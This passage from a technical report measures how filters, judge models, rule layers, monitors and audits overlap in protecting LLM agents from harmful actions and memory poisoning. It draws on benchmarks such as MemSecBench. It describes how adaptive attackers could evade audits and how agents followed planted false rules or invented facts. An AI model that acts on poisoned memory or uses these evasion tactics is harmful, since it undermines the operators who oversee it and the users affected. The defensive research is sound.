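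For Haiku and Opus, both miss rates are 0.1054, so g is also 0.1054. The joint miss rate is 29/560 = 0.0518:

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32

The two judges are therefore worth about 1.3 independent layers. For the rule layer and Opus, g = √(0.1339 × 0.1054) = 0.1188, and the joint miss rate is 7/560 = 0.0125:

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06

A result slightly above 2 means the layers overlapped a little less than independent layers would on average. With so few joint misses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

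The scale has a floor that depends on how unequal the layers are. When the better layer misses only actions that the worse one also misses, the pair is no better than its better member. The joint miss rate then equals the lower of the two miss rates, and the score is

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus, and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus. But if a rule layer misses 52.9% of harmful actions and a judge misses 5%, the floor is 1.65, so the pair could score 1.65 even if the rules add nothing. An operator comparing two stacks should therefore look at how far each scores above its floor. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the two judges, Haiku and Opus, score 0.32, and the rule layer with Opus scores 1.06.

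The score also doesn't measure how well the layers catch harmful actions. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions get a perfect score of 2 but still let a quarter through. The operator needs the joint miss rate to judge safety and the layer score to see how much protection is lost to overlap.

### A better rule layer that added nothing

Yang also tested whether a layer's accuracy on its own predicts what it adds to a stack. For each set of three judges out of the four, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed and a further layer caught. The totals below add the results for the four sets, so they can count the same action more than once. An action sent to a human counts as a miss.

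| Added layer | Missed alone | Additional catches, four stacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with the cloud rule pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud rule pack, a set of extra rules for cloud services, cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth. The gain was real, because the rules were written without reference to the actions Yang used to score them. But the stacks of three judges already caught every action that the pack newly caught, so adding the pack stopped no additional attacks.

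The pack even lowered the rule layer's scores with the judges. On the cloud actions, one pair's score fell from 2.03 to 1.81. The rule layer's own miss rate fell but the joint misses stayed the same, so the judge also missed a larger share of the actions that the rule layer still missed. The pack may still be useful, because it would help an operator with no judges, and a rule can stop an action without a model call.

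This result comes from one rule pack with fewer than 20 new catches, so other packs may do better. An operator can check whether a proposed rule adds coverage by testing it on actions that the whole stack misses. If the rule catches none of them, only speed or cost can justify adding it.

### Escalations counted as catches or misses

Each layer could also return "review", which sends the action to a human. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and the other layers did it for between 2 and 17. Yang had no human reviewers in the test, so the study reports every result twice, once with escalations as catches and once with escalations as misses. The choice reversed five conclusions by Yang's count, although some of the effects shrank rather than disappeared:

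| Conclusion about GPT-5.5 or its stacks | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its miss rate | 1.4%, by far the best judge | 9.8%, an ordinary judge |
| Correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, similar to the rest |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges, on one set of actions | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
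| Harmful actions it adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Layer scores with the Claude judges | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |

The last row matters because the three pairs of Claude judges scored 1.21 to 1.32. A second vendor looks clearly better when escalations count as catches, but about half of that advantage disappears when they count as misses.

In Yang's counts, the ranking of combinations also depends on whether escalations count as misses or catches. If they count as misses, all four judges together missed 19 harmful actions, while the rule layer with any single judge missed between 7 and 14. If they count as catches, the four judges missed only 5, fewer than the rule layer with any one of the Claude models.

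The right miss rate depends on the people who receive the escalations. GPT-5.5 approved 8 harmful actions outright or with only a warning. If a reviewer wrongly approves a fifth of the 47 escalated actions, about 9 more get through, bringing the miss rate to 3.1%. If nobody reads the escalations and the actions run anyway, the company should use the higher figure. If the actions stay blocked until someone replies, blocking prevents the harm but may also hold up legitimate work.

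### Unfamiliar actions and adaptive attackers

People and models wrote the actions specifically for the test, and no attacker adapted them to the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then try to get it past the judge. A score near 2 therefore doesn't show that a stack would stop an attack designed to pass both layers.

Most of the test set also favoured the rules, because Yang's team had tuned them on 300 of the actions and patched them after seeing failures among another 630. On the remaining 189, which cover cloud services and other less familiar areas, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. The rules' errors there may still be fairly independent of a judge's, but the rules would then stop only about half of what the judge misses.

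Results were weaker still on another team's set of shell commands, where every layer missed most of the harmful commands. Pairs that combined rules with a judge scored only 0.43 to 0.49 on the scale from complete overlap to independence, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Rules and judges were still the better combination, but multiplying their miss rates would have greatly underestimated how many harmful commands both missed.

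Model updates can also change the figures. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run under somewhat different conditions. During the main test, the provider used Opus 4.8 to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5, and in 36 of those the switch was visible only in the model name recorded with each call. An operator should log that name and repeat the joint measurement when it changes.

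Alotaibi and Ahmed's jailbreak study, which Yang cites as the closest earlier work, did use adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards around a single model. Yang quotes correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of the study, which the revised results replace. In the revision, no pair of safeguards clearly failed together more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together without any safeguard. The correlation was 0.62 between those two runs and at most 0.65 between any two safeguards. Differences in how easily the model complied with each harmful request explained 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards.

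Together, the six weaker safeguards let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone and 47% predicted from separate tests. All seven together let through only 2%, but nearly all of that protection came from one classifier, which let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another. The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, rather than the predicted 60%, because some safeguards changed what the others received. The tests used older chat models without tools, so the percentages won't carry over to agents. Alotaibi and Ahmed and Yang nevertheless give the same practical advice, which is to measure the assembled stack.

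The overall attack success rate doesn't show what each layer contributes. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separates four outcomes: the model refuses, the model begins and then stops by itself, the agent's software blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. The first three all count as failed attacks, but if the software blocked nearly all of them, the operator knows that the model offers little protection on its own. *MemPoison* does something similar for memory. It uses the log of accepted records, the list of retrieved ones and a rerun without the poison to show whether a defence rejected the poisoned record, the agent never retrieved it, or the agent retrieved it without being affected.

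### Which errors each control can reach

Correlations show that two layers miss the same cases, but not what information either layer would have needed to catch them. Wang, Wen and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the 95 failed agent runs mentioned earlier. For each run, an LLM traced the error to its origin and listed every type of control that could have observed the error and acted on the affected part of the system. It also chose the most direct of these controls.

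| Control | Runs it could have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 70 | 11 |
| Goals, limits and success criteria fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
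| Permission rules at runtime | 30 | 3 |
| Separating untrusted content from instructions | 4 | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

An independent judge can catch the widest range of mistakes, but only if it reads evidence the agent overlooked. A judge that sees only the agent's summary would probably accept the same mistake. Provenance was most often the direct remedy because many agents had invented a fact or result, and a rule against storing unsourced claims would have stopped them.

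The table credits checkpoints with only one run, although a restore would have been enough in the 35 mentioned earlier. This is probably because checkpoints don't detect errors, so something else has to flag a problem before anyone restores one. Even in the 29 of these runs where an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem, no response fully removed the false belief or bad plan. Agents usually changed their next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

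The totals don't show how much the controls overlap. The judge could reach 70 runs and the fixed goals 64, so together they might leave anywhere from 0 to 25 runs uncovered. Multiplying their miss rates would give an estimate of 8 uncovered runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues published their records, so someone could count the actual overlap.

These figures are judgements about what a control could have done, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The runs also involved ordinary mistakes in research and programming tasks, with no attacker. Permission rules and the separation of untrusted content would presumably address more errors in runs with poisoning attacks.

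Some errors came from outside the agents. The model provider's content filter ended 26 of 58 runs of one system, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages would not have seen those answers.

### An audit depends on the monitor

The rest of this argument is an inference, because no published experiment measures how a post-hoc audit combines with a filter and a monitor. An operator can't simply multiply an audit's miss rate with those of the other two layers, because an audit starts only when someone notices harm. In the shopping test by Tan and colleagues, for example, a hijack that stopped just before the purchase would not have triggered an audit.

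Suppose an input filter misses 10.5% of attacks, and a monitor reviews the agent's actions afterwards and also misses 10.5%. An audit fails to find and remove the cause 10% of the time. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.11%, or about one attack in 900. This is wrong even if all three fail independently, because detection and the audit must both succeed for the cause to be removed. The correct calculation is

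share of attacks whose cause remains = f × [u + (1 − u) × a]

Here f is the filter's miss rate, a is the audit's miss rate, and u is the share of attacks that get past the filter and go unnoticed. If customers or staff report a fifth of the attacks that the monitor misses, u is 80% of the monitor's miss rate on attacks that passed the filter.

That last rate depends on how much the monitor and the filter overlap. The table uses Yang's figures for it, with Opus as the filter. The audit's failure rate and the share of outside reports are invented.

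| Monitor | Its miss rate on attacks past the filter | Attacks past the filter that nobody notices | All attacks whose cause remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the filter | 10.5% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Rule layer | 11.9% | 9% | 2.0% |
| Second judge, Haiku | 49.2% | 39% | 4.8% |

With the second judge as monitor, the attacks that pass the filter are also the ones least likely to be audited. A perfect audit would lower the last figure only from 4.8% to 4.1%, because most of the remaining attacks never reach an auditor. Replacing the second judge with the rule layer would lower it to 2.0% without any improvement to the audit. Yang's layers all received the same text. A filter and a monitor usually receive different material, so the overlap between them may be smaller in practice, though an attacker who targets both could make it larger.

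The same dependence biases what an operator learns from audits, because the audited incidents are mostly those that the monitor can recognise. If the operator writes new filter rules based on these incidents, the rules may catch more attacks that the monitor would have caught anyway, as the cloud rule pack caught actions that the judges already stopped. The filter's miss rate would fall, but the unnoticed attacks would continue.

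An operator can check for this by counting how much of the harm reported by customers, suppliers or the bank the monitor had also flagged. If suppliers report 20 wrong payments and the monitor flagged 8 of them, it catches about 40% of the harm that suppliers can see. For the invoice agent, an audit could also start by comparing payments with the supplier register and suppliers' monthly statements, because neither depends on the agent's memory or a model's judgement. This comparison wouldn't reveal harm that involves no wrong payment, such as a poisoned memory that makes the agent favour one of several acceptable suppliers. The operator would have to look for that in the memory itself.

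## Testing the whole system from first attack to recovery

Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. MemSecBench, which Chen and colleagues published that July, covers most of the path from attack to repair. It tests whether a poisoned memory persists, causes harm in a later session and can be repaired.

### Seven checkpoints for one poisoned memory

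MemSecBench contains 310 cases, each built around one false rule. In one of them, a community group is preparing a public event. A planted note claims that, once the list of volunteers is stable, the group may send adults' names and roles to a partner organisation without asking each person again. The case has three stages:

1. **Write.** The agent reads the note while doing a task and may store the rule.
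2. **Execute.** In a later session, a user asks the agent to prepare the event and doesn't mention the rule. The group's current documents require fresh consent from each volunteer. The attack succeeds only if an outside service records that the agent disclosed the names without it.
3. **Forget.** The agent gets a separate copy of the poisoned memory and a general request to check it for unsafe content. It has to remove the false rule and keep the good records.

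Chen and colleagues ran every case once on each of the 24 combinations of two agent harnesses (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three LLMs. The table gives the average pass rates.

| Checkpoint | Requirement | Average | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1 | The memory system accepts a write | 91.1% | All cases |
| Write 2 | The false rule is now in memory | 84.2% | All cases |
| Execute 1 | The agent retrieves it in the later task | 76.1% | All cases |
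| Execute 2 | The agent follows it | 53.7% | All cases |
| Execute 3 | An outside record shows the harm, so the full attack has succeeded | 50.3% | All cases |
| Forget 1 | The false rule is gone or no longer in force | 86.3% | Poisoned cases |
| Forget 2 | Every required good memory survives | 62.5% | Poisoned cases |
| Both Forget checks | Selective repair has succeeded | 56.1% | Poisoned cases |

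The attacks most often failed when agents retrieved the false rule but didn't follow it. When agents did follow it, harm nearly always resulted.

### Why more than four in ten repairs failed

The agents were much better at removing false rules than at keeping good memories. In 30.2% of poisoned cases, they removed the false rule but lost at least one good memory, while in only 6.4% they kept all the good memories but left the false rule in force. An agent that erased its whole memory would pass a check for removing the false rule but fail a check for keeping good memories.

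This mistake is easy to make in these cases because the good memories can be about the same topic and workflow as the poison. The volunteer group has legitimate rules about sharing names, and an agent that deletes everything about sharing names will delete those too. The second check treats losing one good memory the same as losing them all, so the 56.1% figure doesn't show how many good memories the failed repairs deleted.

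Selective repair depended heavily on the harness. With the memory system A-MEM, the three models averaged 90% selective repair under OpenClaw and 31% under Hermes. Resistance to attack didn't predict repair. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing OpenClaw's built-in memory with A-MEM lowered attack success only from 59.0% to 56.5% but raised selective repair from 46.3% to 87.6%.

### Gaps in the benchmark

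Chen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without filters, monitors or permission controls, so their results can't show what an audit adds to these defenses. The Forget stage also isn't quite an audit. The agent repairs a copy of its memory that dates from before the Execute stage. No failure has happened in that copy, and nobody has traced one to its cause. The agent also has no plans or later memories based on the false rule to clean up.

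After the repair, a judge model decides from the contents of the memory whether the false rule is still in force, and the attack isn't repeated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a good memory can survive the repair even if the agent can't find it later. The judge agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 records. That is good enough to distinguish 31% from 90%, but not to say much about the 2.5-point difference in attack success above, especially with one run per case.

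The 84.2% persistence rate may also be higher than in ordinary use. In the volunteer case, the task itself includes a request to save the exception in the planted note to long-term memory, and many users would never ask for that.

Reports from real use suggest that recovery is harder outside a benchmark. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of recovery attempts with coding agents and other agent software. The run recovered fully in 19 of them, partly in 54 and not at all in 45. Of the 15 reports involving rollback, one ended in full recovery. These aren't failure rates, because people are more likely to write about a failed rollback than one that worked. But they show that an available restore command can fail to recover the work, which is a reason to include the restore in the test.

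### Four conditions

To find out what each kind of protection contributes, an operator can run the same attacks with no defence, with online safeguards only, with an audit only, and with both:

1. Decide what counts as harm, how many attacks to run and how long each trial lasts. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Build a clean memory that includes good records on the same topics as the planned poison. Give each condition its own copy, with simulated versions of payment and email tools.
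3. Send the attacks through the routes an outsider could use, mixed with ordinary work.
4. Prepare two sets of tasks that could trigger the poison. Run the first set now and keep the second back.
5. Start an audit only when someone or something reports harm. A simulated customer should report the same kinds of visible harm, after the same delay, in both conditions that include an audit. The monitor's alarms can start an audit only in the combined condition.
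6. After the audit and repair, run both sets of tasks with a fresh agent. In the conditions without an audit, do this at the same point in the trial.
7. Run a set of harmless tasks before the attack, while the defences are active, and again after the repair.

The second set of tasks tests for poison that the audit did not examine. Tan and colleagues did not run such a test. For the invoice agent, the audit might start from a wrong payment in July. The held-out tasks could then include a refund to the same supplier, an employee's question about the supplier's account number and an invoice from one of the supplier's subsidiaries.

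In a similar comparison, *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tested three defences against toxic content, separately and together: cleaning conversation transcripts, rewriting memories and further training of the model. It concludes that each is necessary and that the full set works best. But adding further training to the other two defences did not improve the score on its measure of subtle contamination, which was 0.0012 without the training and 0.0014 with it (lower is better).

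An operator with enough time can also switch off the online safeguards one at a time. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of how memory defences affect harmless tasks and token use, groups the defences by whether they intervene when the agent writes a memory, reads it or acts on it. Those three stages are a sensible place to start.

### Poisoning densities, missing logs and an adaptive attacker

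Testers should repeat the comparison with different shares of poisoned records. Useful levels are 5%, 15%, 25% and 50% of attempted writes, because MemAudit broke down between 15% and 25%. Testers should fix the poisoned share of attempted writes, then measure the poisoned share of records stored in memory. Otherwise the test would not show whether the filter helps the audit by keeping poisoned records rare.

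A separate test should measure how missing logs affect the repair. The operator can hide the identifiers of retrieved memories from the auditor, then the provenance records, and compare the results with those from complete logs. Knowing how much worse the repair becomes can help the operator decide whether to pay for longer log storage.

The adaptive attacker should know the filter's rules, the permission policy and the audit method, and should have a fixed number of attempts. The attacks must also be designed separately for each condition, since one built for an undefended agent may fail against the combined defenses only because nobody adapted it. To defeat an audit, the attacker could plant the same falsehood in several records, avoid contradicting anything in memory, or make good records look responsible for the harm so that the auditor deletes them.

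The attacker should also be able to plant text that the agent will read during recovery, because an attacker who can't restart the original harm may still be able to keep the system from recovering. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) tested agents after a tool call had timed out, when the agent doesn't know whether its action took effect. Malicious text caused no unsafe action in the stronger attacks. However, one model's rate of valid recoveries was 11.1 percentage points lower when such text was present.

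Retinraj's results also show how much the wording of a recovery task matters. When the original action had not taken effect, agents recovered correctly in 39 of 576 runs with the first wording and in all 576 with a clearer one. A team that changed its instructions and its repair method at the same time could easily credit the wrong change for any improvement.

An attacker's success rate per attempt can understate the risk when the number of attempts isn't limited. If 6% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of attackers who succeed within the number of attempts allowed.

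### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before containment | Harmful actions that ran before the agent was stopped, with their cost; count irreversible ones separately | Counting only whether the agent was eventually stopped |
| Detection delay | Time from the first harmful action to the first alarm or report | Leaving out harm that nobody noticed, which makes the average look short |
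| Attack success after repair | Share of all attacks that still work in the final tests, including those that never led to an audit | Counting only the attacks that an auditor examined |
| Good memories lost | Share of good records whose content is gone after the repair, plus the share of repairs that lost any | Counting deleted rows, when another record may hold the same content |
| Recurrence | Of the failures that stopped after the repair, the share that return in later sessions | Testing only the session that was repaired |
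| Task success | Harmless tasks completed, out of all those attempted | Leaving out tasks that a false alarm stopped |
| Cost | Tokens, staff time and delay, for ordinary work and for each incident | Leaving out the people who answer approval requests |

Recurrence needs to be measured separately because some of the rollback repairs described earlier gave a correct answer at first but then failed when a fresh agent used the memory.

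Evaluators have to report harm and usefulness separately, because a combined score can hide a system's failure to do its job. In a pilot test, *Always-On Agents* scored memory systems on 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or logging a rollback, and on 41 checks for leaks and similar failures. A system with no memory passed all 41 checks but performed none of the duties. Across all checks, it scored 77 out of 92, the same as a system that did store facts.

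The choice of denominator can make a better defence look worse. MemSecBench calculates its repair rate only from cases in which the poison reached memory. Suppose an operator runs 100 attacks, and repair works on 90% of the 50 easy ones and 30% of the 50 hard ones. Without a filter, the repair rate is 60% and 40 attacks remain unrepaired. If a new filter blocks all the easy attacks, the repair rate falls to 30%, even though the number left unrepaired also falls, to 35. *MemPoison* avoids this problem in its audit of defences by keeping every valid poisoned run in the denominator, whatever happened to the poison later.

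A completed task can also hide harm, such as an invoice paid twice. Retinraj therefore records separately what the agent proposed, what the software around it allowed and what took effect. When he checked 12 recorded runs this way, the number counted as successes fell from 10 to 8. For the invoice agent, the decision log shows what was proposed and allowed, and the simulated bank shows what took effect.

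The number of good memories lost depends on how much ordinary work the agent does before the repair. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, a typical session changed one of the files or records that hold the agent's state, but the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 across types of use. Rolling back 20 sessions might undo 3 changes for one company and about 40 for another, or fewer if some sessions changed the same item. The test should use the operator's own mix of work and a realistic gap between the attack and the repair.

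### Reading the results of the four conditions

The numbers in this example are invented. The first column gives attack success before any audit, and the second gives it in the final tests.

| Condition | Before any audit | In the final tests |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 60% |
| Online safeguards only | 20% | 20% |
| Audit only | 60% | 25% |
| Both | 20% | 6% |

In the final tests, the safeguards alone reduce attack success to a third of its original level (20/60). The audit alone reduces it to about 42% (25/60). If the two worked independently, the audit would remove the same share of the attacks that got past the safeguards as it does of all attacks. The combination would then leave

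60% × (20/60) × (25/60) = 8.3%

The measured 6% is lower, so the two seem to help each other, perhaps because the filter keeps poison sparse enough for the audit to find. If the result had been 15%, the attacks that passed the safeguards would also have been harder to notice or trace, the kind of correlation the previous section measured between layers. A result of 20% would have meant that the audit added nothing to the safeguards.

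The first column matters more for harm that nobody can undo. Audits don't change its figures, because they cover the period before any audit happens. If each successful attack leaks a customer list, the operator should compare 60% with 20% and ignore the 6%.

### Following 1,000 attacks

The four conditions show whether the combination works. To find where it fails, the operator can count the attacks at each stage. Suppose the operator launches 1,000 attacks on the combined system. The filter lets 200 through, and the permission controls stop 140 of those. The other 60 do some harm. The monitor or a customer notices 48 of them, and an audit and repair follow.

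If the repairs succeed at MemSecBench's average rate of 56.1%, about 27 of the 48 are fully repaired. That leaves 33 of the original 1,000. Using the benchmark's other figures, these divide into:

- 12 that nobody noticed
- about 7 that someone noticed but where the poison is still in force
- about 14 where the poison is gone but the repair also lost good memories

So poison remains after about 19 attacks, not 33. The attacks in the last group are over, though they leave the agent less useful. This calculation uses the 56.1% repair rate from agents that had no filter or permission controls. Attacks that get past both may be harder to repair, so an operator should replace that figure with a rate measured in the combined condition.

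The same calculation shows the effect of changing one part of the system:

| Change | Attacks that do harm | Attacks without a full repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 33 |
| Only half of the harmful attacks are noticed | 60 | 43 |
| All of them are noticed | 60 | 26 |
| Repairs no longer lose good memories when they remove poison | 60 | 19 |
| Permission controls let through 30 attacks instead of 60 | 30 | 17 |

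With these numbers, perfect detection would help less than more careful repair, because so many repairs fail. Stricter permissions help most, and they are the only change in the table that also prevents harm. But they may block more legitimate work, so the operator has to compare the gain with any fall in task success.

### How many runs are enough

The limits given earlier for 30 clean reruns and 300 clean sessions come from a simple formula. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

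p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials with no successful attack | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A limit of nearly one in ten may be acceptable for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but not for one that pays invoices. When Yang tested combined layers, he likewise reported a limit rather than an estimate for any combination that missed nothing.

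Comparing conditions takes many more trials. In the four-condition example, the prediction of 8.3% comes from three measured rates, each with its own sampling error. With 100 attacks per condition, the prediction could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, so a result of 6% would be no evidence that the safeguards and the audit help each other. With 1,000 attacks per condition, the difference between 6% and 8.3% would be barely detectable.

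The trials also have to be independent. If an operator poisons one memory, repairs it and runs 30 tasks, all 30 depend on the same repair. They show that this repair worked on many tasks, but provide little evidence about whether the next repair will work. The operator needs 30 separately poisoned memories to get the figure in the table.

Testing every density, log setting and attacker in every condition soon takes too many runs. Four conditions, four densities, two log settings and two types of attacker make 48 combinations, since log settings matter only in the conditions with an audit. At 300 attacks each, that is 14,400 runs. A smaller team can compare the four conditions thoroughly at one realistic density, then change one factor at a time with fewer runs. Those smaller tests will reveal a collapse like the one MemAudit showed at a quarter of records, but not a change of a few percentage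 points.

### Deciding what to change

Irreversible harm in the combined condition is the clearest reason to add prevention. The operator should put a stricter check on the action that caused the harm or remove the agent's access to the tool. Prevention is also needed when the audit works on lightly poisoned memories but the filter lets in more poison than the audit can handle. The operator can then strengthen the filter or limit how many records one user may add.

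The operator can judge the monitoring by comparing the share of noticed attacks that still work after the repair with the share of all harmful attacks that still work. If these shares are, for example, 5% and 35%, the audit is working but too few attacks reach it. The operator should then add a check that uses evidence the monitor doesn't have, such as a supplier's monthly statement. The monitoring also needs to improve if the detection delay is longer than the undo window.

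If people notice the harm but the attack still works after the repair, the repair method is at fault. If the attack fails on the tasks the auditor saw but works on tasks withheld from the auditor, the audit has missed related records, and the operator should revoke everything that came from the same source. If the repair removes good memories along with the poisoned ones, provenance records may allow more precise deletion. If the failure returns with a fresh agent, the repair probably removed a false record without restoring the true one. If repairs fail only when logs are missing, the operator should fix the logging before replacing the repair method.
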